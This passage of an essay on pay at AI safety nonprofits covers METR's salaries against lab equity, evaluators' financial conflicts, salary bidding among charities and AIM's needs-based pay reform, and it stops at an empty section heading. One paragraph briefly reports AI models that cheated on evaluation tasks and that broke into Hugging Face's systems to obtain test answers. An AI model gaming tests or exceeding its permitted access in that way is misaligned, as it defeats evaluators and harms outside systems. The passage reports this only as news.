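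Barnes may mean that hardly anyone has the skills METR wants at any salary. METR selects candidates mainly through work tests, and usually adds a paid trial of about two days. If most candidates fail these, more pay would help only by persuading better people to apply. But her remark is also compatible with pay being too low. A salary of $503,000 is about half Epoch AI's estimate of an ordinary lab researcher's pay, and METR's president, Chris Painter, pointed out in the same article that METR's pay is similar to the companies' but without stock.

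METR grew from about 20 people in early 2025 to 31 that September, then added only four in the next eleven months, when its salaries were at their highest. But lab shares rose much faster than METR's salaries in those months, so its total offer may have become less competitive. Staff numbers therefore don't show whether higher salaries help METR compete with labs. The most useful evidence would be how many people METR makes offers to and how many of them choose a lab instead.

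METR's funders could probably afford to match the labs' total pay. An extra $600,000 a year for each of its 35 staff would cost $21 million. Doing the same for 300 researchers across the field would cost $180 million, about a tenth of what Manifund expects funders to give in 2026. But if lab shares rose 2.4 times again, the cost would be $432 million, and much of it would go to people who had no lab offer. The labs could also always pay more, since Anthropic's outstanding staff awards alone are worth more than a hundred times the field's funding for the year.

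### Matching the labs or offering something else

METR's work shows why a nonprofit might still want to match lab pay. Its ideal candidate in 2023 had substantial experience with frontier language models, which most people gain at a lab. An organisation can't check the labs' claims well if everyone who understands the newest models works for the labs. Pay may also affect honesty. An evaluator on a modest salary who hopes to work at a lab later has a reason not to annoy it, and higher pay would weaken that reason.

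Sanders and Schneier think universities and mission-driven laboratories should not bid against frontier labs for staff. They argue that research is a team effort and that strong institutions achieve more than lone geniuses. A study of publications from 1900 to 2011 found that papers by larger groups had consistently greater impact, and the most cited scientists tend to have their biggest successes in papers with many authors. Sanders and Schneier would rather raise pay for doctoral students and junior researchers, and limit pay growth for prominent professors.

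The evidence about teams doesn't quite support the conclusion about pay. A paper with fifty authors may have succeeded because one exceptional person chose the question and persuaded the other 49 to work on it. The disagreement with Epoch AI is over whether several good researchers can replace one excellent one. They often can't when computing power limits the number of experiments, but they often can when there is a lot of careful work to get through. METR seems to have plenty of that work. In March 2026 it was hiring mainly to run and improve its tests, and wanted skill in software engineering and carrying out projects more than in research science. A nonprofit like that may do better with four engineers on $300,000 each than with one star on $1.2 million, provided it already has someone who can lead the engineers.

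High pay doesn't guarantee loyalty, even at companies that can offer shares. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that several researchers Meta had recruited at great expense soon left, and that in July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. A nonprofit that recruited a researcher with money alone could also lose them.

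Sanders and Schneier advise institutions to compete on intellectual freedom, civic purpose and protection from political or corporate interference. Freedom to publish is the easiest of these to price. The median doctoral student in Sauermann and Roach's survey wanted 18 per cent more pay to give it up, which on $400,000 comes to $72,000, or about an eighth of the $600,000 gap in the example. Some people value publishing far more, but for a typical researcher the other attractions have to make up most of the difference.

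Responsibility may be the most important of those attractions. In June 2026 METR, which has 35 people, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and told the company before release that the model had cheated repeatedly on difficult tasks. The next month OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to help investigate. Few researchers at a lab with 5,300 employees will have that much influence over how the world learns of such an incident. Nonprofit staff also depend less on a company's permission to speak, though METR relies on labs for early access to their models.

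Painter suggested that more lab employees might join METR once there are clear rules for outside scrutiny. Congress was then considering a bill that would require developers of large models to undergo independent safety audits. If he is right, a law that gave evaluators authority could help METR recruit without raising salaries.

METR's approach seems sensible for most posts. It pays enough cash that lab employees needn't take a lower salary, and relies on the appeal of the work to make up for the lack of equity. Matching a lab's total pay makes sense only for the occasional hire who would improve a whole team's work.

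### Paying risk evaluators in cash

The lack of shares may be an advantage for people who judge whether a company's AI is safe. Suppose a lab's own evaluator has $2 million of unvested shares and finds a problem that would delay a new model. If the delay would reduce the share price by 5 per cent, reporting the problem would cost the evaluator $100,000. A colleague paid the same amount in cash would lose nothing. Most evaluators would surely report a clear danger either way, but many of their results are ambiguous, and money can influence how hard someone looks at those.

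After resigning, Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. That makes his warnings easier to trust, although he still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 applies the same principle to independent reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company, according to Transformer.

Owning shares gives evaluators some reason to be careful, since a disaster could ruin the company. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, while the public could lose much more, so an evaluator with shares still has too little reason to worry about the worst outcomes. The evaluator also gains from every successful release, and releases are far more common than disasters.

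Paying a lab's evaluators in cash instead of shares would remove one source of pressure on them, but they still wouldn't be independent, because the lab could dismiss them or deny them promotion. The lab could easily afford it, and evaluators might accept a smaller amount because cash is less risky than shares.

Nonprofits pay in cash, but the people they recruit from frontier labs may still have a financial stake in their former employer. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for METR could arrive with millions of dollars in vested shares and be unable to sell most of them for months. In the meantime, the nonprofit could keep that person away from evaluations of Anthropic, or have someone with no shares check their work. That would be awkward for a small team, since the new recruit probably understands Anthropic's models best.

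### Recruits who come for the money

Advocates of pay restraint fear that high pay attracts people who care mainly about pay, and at least one very generous employer shares that fear. In August 2026 a source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was concerned that new recruits were coming for the money and not the mission. The Next Web reported that people online quickly replied that his company pays the most. The reply is fair, but it supports his concern, because if high pay does have this effect, one would expect to see it at Anthropic.

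Anthropic tries to detect such people in a values interview that every candidate must pass. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result. Others remembered a more general question about trading revenue for safety. A former employee said the wording varies because interviewers get suggested questions, not a full script. Two former employees said the question was new, though anonymous posts on Blind, a workplace discussion site, suggest that Anthropic was asking it in 2025.

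The answers are hard to interpret. One person wrote on Blind that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy, and that the interviewer hadn't seemed to like it. But someone can care a great deal about safety and still be upset to lose several million dollars. Asking whether they would support the decision would be more informative. A candidate who cares only about the shares can easily guess what the interviewer wants to hear, especially now that the question is public. Some applicants spend more than $4,000 on private coaching.

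An employer with shares to give could test the same thing with real choices, for example by letting candidates exchange part of their equity for a contribution to safety research. That would have the weaknesses of any test based on giving up pay, particularly when some applicants are already rich. A safety nonprofit in effect applies a similar test, because everyone who joins it from a lab has turned down shares.

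Anthropic also doesn't negotiate pay, which makes matching its offers slightly more practical. A nonprofit knows the figure it has to match, and the candidate can't use the nonprofit's offer to get a higher one from Anthropic.

### Salaries paid for by lab employees

The shares that attract researchers to labs may also end up funding salaries at nonprofits. An Anthropic employee who donated $4.4 million, a tenth of the average award, could fund eleven researchers on $400,000 for a year. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient Giving, has written that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims.

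A reviewer in that position would depend on the company it reviews, even if the company gave it no money directly. Suppose a nonprofit with a $3 million payroll gets $1.2 million of it from Anthropic employees. A damning evaluation of Anthropic could offend those donors and reduce the value of the shares they planned to give. The director could be aware of this when editing the report even if nobody made a threat. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. Readers may also distrust a favourable evaluation even if it is honest.

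Nonprofits differ on whether they take money from AI companies and their staff. According to Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. METR said it has usually been stricter in practice. By August it was taking no money from frontier labs or their employees, although it accepts free computing power. Epoch AI takes money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from lab employees.

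METR's rule suits an organisation whose main product is trustworthy judgements of particular companies. The rule excludes what may soon be one of the field's largest sources of money, but Barnes says METR can raise enough without it. A group that works on the mathematics of alignment and never assesses companies has less to lose by accepting that money. It should still sell any donated shares immediately, so that it doesn't end up owning part of a lab.

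Giving through a pooled fund reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Coefficient Giving invites donors with more than $250,000 a year to give to join its funds, and its own staff choose the recipients, so a nonprofit doesn't have to please any individual donor. But the size of the fund would still depend on lab shares, and the grantmakers might hesitate to support work that their new donors dislike.

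Transformer suspects that little of the money lab employees donate will reach groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, and that more will go to research and evaluation that labs find useful. If so, these donations would influence which kinds of safety work can pay well. An evaluator that labs approve of could offer a salary of $400,000, while a campaign to stop the labs might struggle to offer $100,000. A researcher with children who thought the two jobs about equally valuable would have a clear financial reason to choose the evaluator.

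## How one organisation's pay affects the others

Nonprofits compete with one another for staff and donations. They have a reason to pay more than their peers to attract the best staff, but also a reason to pay less so that donors think they are efficient.

### Bidding for the same people

*Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why* argues that employers in effective altruism bid against each other until they all pay too much. A talented person's work is worth far more to an employer than their salary, so each employer gains by offering a little more than the others. The others then match the offer, and each organisation employs the same people as before at a higher salary.

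Suppose two safety nonprofits each employ ten researchers on $150,000, and each researcher's work is worth $500,000 a year at either one. If only one nonprofit raises pay to $170,000, two researchers leave the other to join it. The table shows the value of each nonprofit's work minus its payroll:

| | Nonprofit A | Nonprofit B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay $150,000 | $3.50m | $3.50m | $7.00m |
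| Only A pays $170,000 | $3.96m | $2.80m | $6.76m |
| Both pay $170,000 | $3.30m | $3.30m | $6.60m |

A and B are each better off paying $170,000, whatever the other does. If both do it, each spends $200,000 more a year for the same staff. The researchers gain that $400,000 and could donate it, but according to the post, most people would probably spend a raise on themselves.

According to the post, high salaries at rich organisations could also harm new ones, which can't match that pay at a stage when one talented recruit could change their future. A well-funded cause can similarly attract people from a poorly funded one, and those who move have a motive to convince themselves that the better-paid work matters more.

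The example assumes there are only twenty researchers. If the higher salary also brought in people from outside the field, each would add $330,000 a year after their pay, so two would more than cover the $400,000, while one would fall slightly short. Several people who replied to the post made this objection, and the Mexican experiment supports it, since higher pay there attracted more capable applicants.

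The pool of candidates for AI safety jobs is growing. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were making serious efforts to enter the field. They were responding to calls for more people, though, so their interest doesn't show how many more people higher pay would attract.

It can also be hard to say who is a newcomer. Beth Barnes has estimated that only two or three of METR's employees were working full time on technical AI safety before they joined, and says she tries not to pull people away from other good work. A critic replied by naming 14 staff, including Barnes, and said they had long been part of the AI safety community and would probably be working on a related project if METR didn't exist. Some of them had come from grantmaking, student groups or summer fellowships, so they were newcomers by Barnes's definition but not by the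 critic's.

The supply of research leads is the slowest to grow, because it takes years to become one. Employers also have the most reason to bid for them. In the short run, this bidding mostly moves research leads between organisations, although their high pay may persuade more junior people to stay in the field and gain experience.

The post's example, an office manager's job in New York, fits its theory less well. New York has many office managers, so an employer there has little need to outbid another charity for one. According to the post, the job paid $85,000 to $100,000 when the usual salary in the city was about $55,000. A commenter replied that Google paid its office managers $85,000 and that this job, which involved setting up a new office, was probably harder than most.

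Some commenters defended bidding for staff because people can use high salaries to judge where they are most useful. Others pointed out that a high salary may instead reflect careless budgeting, internal problems that make a job hard to fill, or an employer that is itself a funder. AI safety salaries seem to depend heavily on how much money each organisation has raised, so they are only as good a guide to usefulness as the funders' judgement.

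### The GiveWell exchange

GiveWell researches global health charities and directs donations to those it considers most effective. It doesn't work on AI, but a debate about its salaries raised a problem that any well-funded nonprofit can cause. In *Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers*, the economist Seema Jayachandran suspected that many GiveWell staff earn more than they would in their next-best job, and that this job is often at another charity. Some would then stay at GiveWell even if they thought they could do more good elsewhere, a problem called job lock.

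She acknowledged that paying more than similar organisations can also do good, by attracting people who would otherwise have worked outside the charity sector or by moving staff to an employer that makes better use of them. Her preferred solution was for all nonprofits to pay more.

Jayachandran knew of two recent cases in which charities had tried to recruit people from GiveWell and the Gates Foundation. Both candidates liked the new job but would have had to take a large pay cut. The charities felt unable to match their salaries, because the recruits would have earned more than their supervisors and many other people would have needed raises. The next-best candidates were close enough in quality that the total cost wasn't justified, which suggests that job lock did limited harm in these two cases.

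GiveWell's tax return for 2024, in ProPublica's *The Clear Fund* (GiveWell's legal name), lists these salaries among others:

| Role | Pay in 2024, before benefits |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | $424,805 |
| Director of research | $333,147 |
| Senior programme officer | $291,908 |
| Principal researcher | $262,052 |
| Programme officer | $207,296 |
| Senior researcher | $204,365 |

When someone posted the previous year's salaries in the discussion, a person who runs a charity in northern Uganda wrote that for its first five years it had raised less each year than any one of them. He guessed that most of GiveWell's top staff would struggle to earn more than $200,000 in business. Another commenter went through their careers. The chief executive had come from Bridgewater, a hedge fund that pays new analysts about $250,000, and one of the economists could have been earning $500,000 in industry.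 The case that they could earn more in business was weaker for two people who had spent most of their careers in research at nonprofits. The man who runs the Ugandan charity conceded that he had probably been wrong.

This defence shows that GiveWell's leaders could earn more elsewhere, but job lock depends on which job they would otherwise take. GiveWell's salary brings an economist who would otherwise join a hedge fund into charity work, but it may keep one who dislikes finance from joining a smaller charity. Jayachandran therefore suggested that GiveWell and Coefficient Giving publish figures on where their staff come from, where they go next and what they earn there.

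A GiveWell employee replied that GiveWell compares its pay with that of organisations that do similar work and hire similar people. Its written policy doesn't take into account how its salaries affect which charities people work for.

Another defence is that well-paid staff donate some of the money. Sam Anschell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, had donated or declined a little over half his income that year. But as Jayachandran told another commenter who made this argument, an employer could pay less and donate the difference itself, so staff donations don't justify paying more than other charities do.

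### Why funders pay more than the groups they fund

A former chief economist of IDinsight, a research group, described a steady flow of top staff from nonprofits to funders, including GiveWell and Coefficient Giving. He attributed it to money rather than careful thought about where people are most useful. Funders can afford higher salaries, while the nonprofits they support have tight budgets and worry that donors will see large salaries on the nonprofits' tax returns. He also found giving money away easier and more fun than raising it. Another commenter added that funders offer safer jobs. If the work is more pleasant and secure, funders should be able to pay less.

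Whether a salary looks high or low can depend on which kind of organisation it is compared with. GiveWell's *2025 CEO Compensation Review* (2025) compared its chief executive's base salary, by then $433,800, with salaries at 23 similar organisations. Chief executives at the foundations received about 41 per cent more in total than those at the other nonprofits. GiveWell's base salary was at the 61st percentile compared with the nonprofits but only the 14th compared with the foundations.

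When boards set pay by looking at similar organisations, a raise at one employer can lead to raises at others. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* cites an analysis of more than 27,000 American nonprofits, which found that chief executives' pay depended strongly on what managers of similar-sized organisations earned and only modestly on their performance. Even a board that wants only to pay the average can help to push the average up. The average base salary among the 23 organisations in GiveWell's comparison group was about $486,000. If the 12 organisations below the average all raised pay to that figure, the average would rise to $544,000, and 17 of the 23 would then be below it.

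Coefficient Giving also pays more than many of the groups it could fund. Coefficient Giving's *[CLOSED] GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a job advertisement from the spring of 2026, offered programme officers $225,000 to $280,000. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, paid its chief executive $238,000 in 2024, which is below the middle of that range. However, METR's lowest advertised research salary in March 2026 was above the top of the range. Coefficient Giving typically employs its American staff through a company that isn't a charity, which makes their pay harder for the public to see.

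### When a raise helps the shared cause

Hiring someone from another nonprofit can do more good than harm, depending on whom each employer would have hired instead. Suppose a safety funder offers $40,000 more than planned to recruit a researcher from a nonprofit. The researcher's work is worth $600,000 a year to the cause at the funder and $500,000 at the nonprofit, which can find only a replacement whose work is worth $300,000. The other candidates would otherwise work outside AI safety. In thousands of dollars a year:

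| | Funder has a strong second choice | Funder has a weak second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's work at the funder | 600 | 600 |
| Second choice's work | 550 | 250 |
| Extra pay | 40 | 40 |
| Funder's gain | 10 | 310 |
| Nonprofit's loss | 200 | 200 |
| Effect on the shared cause | −190 | +110 |

The raise benefits the funder in both columns. In the left-hand column it harms the cause, because the funder gets someone slightly better than its second choice, while the nonprofit has to replace the researcher with someone much worse. The funder knows how good its second choice is but may have little idea how hard the researcher will be to replace.

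AI safety funders may often be in the right-hand column. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which promotes jobs on Coefficient Giving's AI teams, argues that too few people can identify good projects for the money now available. In 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a managing director at Coefficient Giving estimates that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that without them the money would usually sit in an account for another year. If that delay reduced the value of the grants by even a tenth, the loss would be $3 million, far more than most researchers' work is worth in these examples.

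Both sources have an interest in this argument, since Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours. More grants create more jobs for people who can run projects. If a funder recruits these people from nonprofits, it may have fewer people to fund even as the money it has to give grows.

### Paying people to leave

Coefficient Giving has tried to reduce job lock without cutting salaries. Anschell told Jayachandran that it had begun offering a modest severance payment to staff who leave voluntarily, and several colleagues had since moved to lower-paid jobs at other nonprofits. He couldn't say whether more would leave if Coefficient Giving paid less.

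Suppose a programme officer earning $207,000 could do more good at a charity that pays $140,000. They would accept a pay cut of $40,000 but not $67,000, so they stay. Three months' severance, about $52,000, would cover the difference for roughly nine months, but the lower salary would continue after that. The charity could hire them by offering $167,000. Severance is probably more useful to someone who wants to start an organisation or needs a few months to look for a job.

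Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation that gave away all its money and closed, increased severance for every three years that someone stayed. Its paper *Retaining Engaged Staff* calls this an obvious incentive to stay, although people who left before their planned date could still receive part of the money if the foundation could manage without them. A funder that wants to reduce job lock should offer a payment that doesn't grow with time.

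### Looking cheap to donors

Donors often judge a charity by how much it achieves per dollar, and low salaries improve that figure. Suppose a charity's two founders could each earn $90,000 in similar work but pay themselves $35,000 each. The charity spends $400,000 a year, but would spend $510,000 if it paid them the full $90,000. Its results therefore look 22 per cent cheaper, which gives a rival with better-paid founders a reason to cut those founders' pay.

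Some effective altruists argue that charities should treat this forgone pay as a donation. In one of their examples, a malaria charity saves a life for every €3,000 it receives, and its staff have given up €100 in pay for each life saved. The full cost per life is €3,100, so the staff's share of the inputs is 3.2 per cent. Dividing €100 by €3,000 would overstate their share slightly, at 3.3 per cent, and the error grows with the sacrifice. If the staff had given up €1,500 per life, dividing by €3,000 would credit them with half of the life instead of a third.

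The proposed remedy is to estimate every charity's costs as if it paid market salaries. Suppose two groups each train 40 safety researchers a year. The first pays market salaries and spends $2 million, while the second spends $1.6 million because its staff give up $400,000 in pay. Their reported costs per trainee are $50,000 and $40,000, but at market salaries both would be $50,000. The first group would then have no reason to cut pay to look more cost-effective.

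A donor may still do more good by giving to the group with lower salaries. With an extra $400,000, that group could train ten more people if its new staff also accepted low pay, but only eight if they needed full salaries. Market-rate accounting is accurate in the second case and undervalues the group in the first. Low pay is unlikely to last if it depends on founders who are living on their savings, so a donor making a long grant should give less weight to the savings from low pay.

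The result also depends on the benchmark. Ten engineers like the one on $190,000 in the earlier example forgo $2.1 million a year measured against the lab rate, which is more than their whole payroll, but only $500,000 measured against their best offers. The second figure is better, but a funder would find it much harder to check.

### Sharing credit between donors and staff

A share of the inputs is not the same as counterfactual impact, which is the difference that one contribution makes when everything else stays the same. Without the donor's €3,000, the malaria charity would save nobody. Without the staff's €100, it could still use the €3,000 to pay for 97 per cent of the work. Assuming that it can save lives in proportion to its spending, the credit works out as follows:

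| Method | Donor | Staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 96.8% | 3.2% | 100% |
| Counterfactual impact | 100% | 3.2% | 103.2% |
| Shapley value | 98.4% | 1.6% | 100% |

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could join. The staff's sacrifice adds nothing if they join before the donor and 3.2 per cent if they join after, so the average is 1.6 per cent.

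A donor deciding whether to give should use counterfactual impact, because it accounts for what will happen if they don't. But a movement that adds up everyone's counterfactual impact will count some lives more than once. Input shares avoid double counting, but they can be a poor guide to choices. For example, a volunteer group may deserve only part of the credit for its results and still be the best place for the next donation, if the volunteers would have nothing to do without it.

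Researchers who want to work on AI safety can save nonprofits money even when they earn the full market rate, because their interest in the work lowers that rate. Suppose nonprofits can fill 20 posts at $150,000 only because many researchers want to work on AI safety, and would have to pay $200,000 if fewer did. Together, those researchers save the nonprofits $1 million a year. Supporters of the proposal sometimes say that staff on full market pay deserve no share of the credit, which overlooks this effect.

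### What donors infer from pay

Some donors like low pay because they find a charity's work hard to judge and take the sacrifice as evidence that its staff believe in it. In the debate about forgone pay, one donor said he trusted a fund manager more for working without a salary. He also admired charity leaders who slept on volunteers' sofas when they travelled. He was uninspired by a $227,461 salary for a chief operating officer at the Centre for Effective Altruism, though he could see the reasons for it.

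The fund manager replied that he was far from poor, since he had successful investments and good job offers. Donors who reward visible sacrifice may therefore favour organisations with wealthy founders.

GiveWell also has to consider such donors. The consultant who compared its chief executive's pay with that of peers suggested a raise of up to 20 per cent, but advised staying towards the lower end that year. The review warned that donors might not welcome a large raise. The raise would have cost about $87,000, a tiny sum compared with the $364 million GiveWell granted in 2024.

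### What funders could change

Large funders are better placed than any single charity to stop low pay from giving grant applicants an advantage. If they compared applicants as if all of them paid market salaries, and asked how much the next hire would cost, a founder who took full pay would be at less of a disadvantage. They could also fund raises that smaller groups can't afford. In both of Jayachandran's cases, a grant covering raises for the recruit's colleagues would have removed the obstacle.

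Longer grants would help too, because a charity with money for only one year can't safely promise a high salary. *Show Me The Money*, a report by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal charities, found that 63 per cent of foundations favoured giving more grantees flexible, multi-year funding, but most had no plans to do so. Anschell thought higher pay in animal advocacy had made the field more professional and reduced harassment, because employers with more applicants can replace a problematic employee more easily. Uniformly higher pay can therefore do some good even if it doesn't change who works where.

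*Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why* suggests holding pay down with a common salary formula, agreed among either funders or employers. A lawyer who has worked on antitrust and AI safety warned that American courts would very likely treat an agreement between employers as illegal in itself, whatever their share of the job market. The law applies to nonprofits too. Donors' preference for lower salaries would be no defence, because the harm is to workers, and the employers almost certainly couldn't claim to be a single organisation.

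The lawyer thought it might be less risky for a funder to set a common salary cap as a condition of its grants. He cited, among other cases, *State Oil Co. v. Khan* (1997), about a supplier that limited what a petrol station could charge. Courts weigh the effects of such restrictions case by case. Several funders that agreed on a cap would probably face more legal risk than one acting alone.

Even a lawful cap could leave the nonprofits worse off, because the labs wouldn't have to follow it. In the example with 20 researchers, holding salaries at $150,000 instead of $170,000 saves the two nonprofits $400,000 a year. But if two researchers left for a lab as a result, the remaining 18 would produce work worth $6.3 million a year more than their pay, compared with $6.6 million for all 20 at the higher salary.

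## Pay policies and voluntary salary reductions

AI safety nonprofits and the organisations around them mostly set pay in one of four ways. Some match what similar organisations pay, some pay each person a fixed fraction of what they could earn in industry, and some pay according to need. Others offer a full salary and let anyone ask for less. METR also uses a benchmark, but it tries to match base salaries at AI labs rather than pay at other charities.

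### Three employees under four policies

Suppose a nonprofit has three research engineers. A recent graduate could earn $150,000 at a software company and has few expenses. A parent with a mortgage and two children could earn $240,000 and needs a salary of $150,000. A former lab engineer earned $1 million a year, including shares, and has large savings. The parent and the former lab engineer do the same job.

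The peer rate is $110,000 for a new graduate and $190,000 for an experienced engineer, and the nonprofit would offer the same salaries under a policy of full pay with an optional cut. The fixed fraction is 70 per cent, up to a cap of $400,000. Needs-based salaries start at $70,000. The graduate and the former lab engineer both ask for that minimum when pay depends on need, and the former lab engineer would also cut their pay to $70,000 if they had the option. In thousands of dollars a year:

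| Employee | Industry pay | Peer benchmark | 70% of industry pay | Needs-based pay | Full pay, optional cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent graduate | 150 | 110 | 105 | 70 | 110 |
| Parent with a mortgage | 240 | 190 | 168 | 150 | 190 |
| Former lab engineer | 1,000 | 190 | 400 | 70 | 70 |
| Total payroll | | 490 | 673 | 290 | 370 |

Setting salaries as a fraction of industry pay costs more than twice as much as setting them by need, and most of the extra money goes to the person with the most savings. The former lab engineer gets $232,000 more than the parent for the same job. That could be worthwhile if the engineer would otherwise have stayed at the lab, but not if they had already decided to leave.

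Needs-based pay is the cheapest, but the graduate gives up more than half of what they could earn in industry and may leave once their friends start buying homes. If it has a ceiling, it can also pay too little to the people it is meant to help. If the top of the scale were $157,500 and the parent's needs rose to $175,000, neither needs-based pay nor 70 per cent of industry pay would be enough, but the peer rate would.

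Full pay with an optional cut should attract the same people as the benchmark, because the offers are identical. It saves $120,000 here, but all of that comes from one person, who may change their mind next year.

### Benchmarks and formulas

An organisation can easily adopt benchmarking without specifying which employers it compares itself with. Effective Ventures UK, a charity that has housed several effective altruism projects, sets all salaries by "industry norms" and staff experience, under a policy that its trustees review (EV UK, 2025). For an engineer, the industry could mean other charities or technology companies, and the salaries would be very different.

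Many charities benchmark pay informally. In December 2018 Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities, sent a survey to 51 charities in animal advocacy and effective altruism, and 20 replied. Only three used formal paid reports, and four had no method. Eight based their pay bands on another organisation's, a practice that can spread one employer's mistake to several others.

Giving What We Can publishes a salary calculator and shows in each offer letter how it reached the salary. The calculator usually gives salaries above those at most nonprofits but below those at companies, and pay rises less with seniority than it does at companies. The charity wants staff to be able to donate a tenth of their income comfortably.

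Its staff disagreed most about whether pay should depend on where someone lives. One commenter objected that paying more in expensive cities subsidises people who choose to live there. Another replied that people with a home, a spouse's job and children at school can't easily move, and suggested adjusting pay for half the difference in living costs.

### Lightcone's 70 per cent

Lightcone Infrastructure runs a conference venue in Berkeley and LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place. In 2021 Lightcone announced that it would pay 30 per cent less than industry. It expected salaries to start at $150,000 plus healthcare, and was open to paying $315,000 to someone who could earn $450,000 elsewhere.

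Lightcone's policy is still to pay 70 per cent of what someone would make in industry, but now with a cap of around $300,000 to $400,000. Lightcone explains that it can't pay 70 per cent of the salaries of $5 million or more that some people get in AI. A $300,000 cap affects anyone who could earn more than about $429,000 in industry, and a $400,000 cap raises that threshold to about $571,000. An ordinary lab researcher on $1 million would give up 60 to 70 per cent of their pay, compared with 30 per cent for most staff.

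Lightcone has also set a minimum salary. *Hiring*, its advertisement for someone to run the venue, offered 30 per cent below industry pay or $120,000, whichever was higher. The minimum raises pay for anyone who would earn less than about $171,000 elsewhere. Without it, the philosopher from the earlier example, whose best other offer was $90,000, would get $63,000.

Oliver Habryka, who founded Lightcone, told readers of its announcement in 2021 that he might estimate what someone could earn by asking an outsider or asking the candidate for evidence. He had also encouraged people to look seriously at other jobs after he made them an offer, so that both sides would be confident in the choice. That seems fair to candidates, but someone who doesn't look for other offers may end up with a lower salary for the same work.

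Readers of the announcement argued about whether the discount was fair. One reader defended it with the example of two neighbours who both want a hedge between their gardens. If one is a landscaper who normally charges $100 an hour, the other shouldn't have to pay the full rate, because the landscaper will enjoy the hedge too. Someone replied that if the hedge benefits many other people, they should all contribute and pay the landscaper in full, and the landscaper can then decide whether to donate. This reply, which supports full pay with an optional cut, is more convincing for AI safety, where nearly all the benefit goes to people outside the organisation.

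Another reader couldn't see why $150,000 would be too little for anyone who wasn't buying a house or sending a child to college. An occasional contractor for Lightcone answered that wanting a house and children is extremely normal, and that people in the Bay Area had stopped noticing what they sacrificed to live there. *Considerations on Compensation*, a response to the same debate, argued that an employer in a hurry shouldn't aim to be only slightly better than a candidate's next-best option. It also said the discount probably wouldn't do much for a charity's reputation, because most people would react similarly to headlines about engineers earning $300,000 and $500,000.

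### AIM's needs-based reform

The best-documented change in pay policy was outside AI safety, at AIM (formerly Charity Entrepreneurship), a London incubator that trains people to start charities, mainly in global health and animal welfare. AIM had a reputation for extreme frugality. Its pay was supposed to depend on need but was nearly flat. Until it reformed the policy in 2026, all its staff earned between about £42,000 and £55,000 for full-time work, and its co-founder took the lowest salary for most of the organisation's history.

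AIM had lost its preferred candidate at least three times in 18 months over a gap of around £5,000 a year. Salary was also the most common reason that promising people gave for turning down its approaches. In April 2026 it surveyed its staff:

| Survey result | Share of staff |
|---|---|
| Relied on a partner, family or friends to make their finances work | 47% |
| Were saving less for the long term than they would like | 88% |
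| Were at least somewhat likely to look for another job within a year if their pay stayed the same | 35% |
| Supported needs-based pay | 94% |

Staff also tended to feel uncomfortable asking for a salary that met their needs, and AIM described a subtle culture of shame about money.

AIM then reviewed the policies of ten other organisations, tested a draft on some of the team, and had lawyers and its board approve the result. The new range for full-time staff in London is £40,000 to £90,000, and salaries don't depend on seniority, performance or market rates. Elsewhere, AIM adjusts the range by half the difference in living costs, so in a city 40 per cent more expensive than London it would be £48,000 to £108,000.

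Employees work out their budget on a template that AIM never sees. They then ask for a single salary figure and explain the main circumstances behind it, such as children, health or debt. AIM doesn't negotiate the figure or question anyone's way of life. It accepts requests that fit the policy and that it can afford. It reviews pay every April and whenever someone's circumstances change.

When AIM let staff choose their own pay up to a ceiling, the average salary rose by about £10,000, and requests were well below the ceiling. Nearly everyone outside AIM who heard the plan had called it insane, because they expected all the staff to ask for the maximum. The result is good evidence that a small group of committed people will show restraint when they choose their own pay, but weaker evidence about how a large organisation or a group of strangers would behave.

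AIM has slightly more than 20 staff, so the rise probably costs it more than £200,000 a year. It could have closed three £5,000 gaps for £15,000 a year if it had been willing to pay those recruits more than similar colleagues. The reform is therefore worth its cost mainly if it keeps existing staff or attracts people who would never have applied before.

The survey can't show whether it will do either, because it covered only people who had accepted AIM's old salaries and stayed. Those with children, debts or better offers were more likely to have left or never applied. Their absence makes the old salaries look easier to live on than they would have been for all the people AIM might have hired. The survey could also overstate support for needs-based pay, since people who dislike the idea had less reason to join. AIM acknowledges that its existing staff aren't representative, and expects future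 employees to use more of the range.

The sample was also small. The four percentages in the table would fit 17 respondents, with 8, 15, 6 and 16 of them giving the answers listed. If so, two people changing their answers would move any result by about 12 percentage points. Staff who knew that the survey might lead to a raise had some reason to sound dissatisfied. The 35 per cent were saying what they might do, and people often end up doing something different. The number of staff who resign over the next two years will be better evidence.

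AIM's pay habits also affected the charities it helped to start, whose founders set their own salaries from their first grants. These salaries fell within a narrow range even though the founders' circumstances differed widely, and AIM had heard of serious financial strain among some of them. It now advises founders to pay themselves what they need for a modest life, with no ceiling, though they may save less in the first year. A reader asked whether better pay at AIM would draw people away from founding charities. AIM replied that its staff and founders overlap less than one might expect, and that only four of its staff had gone through its founder programme.

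### Kaufman's pay cut

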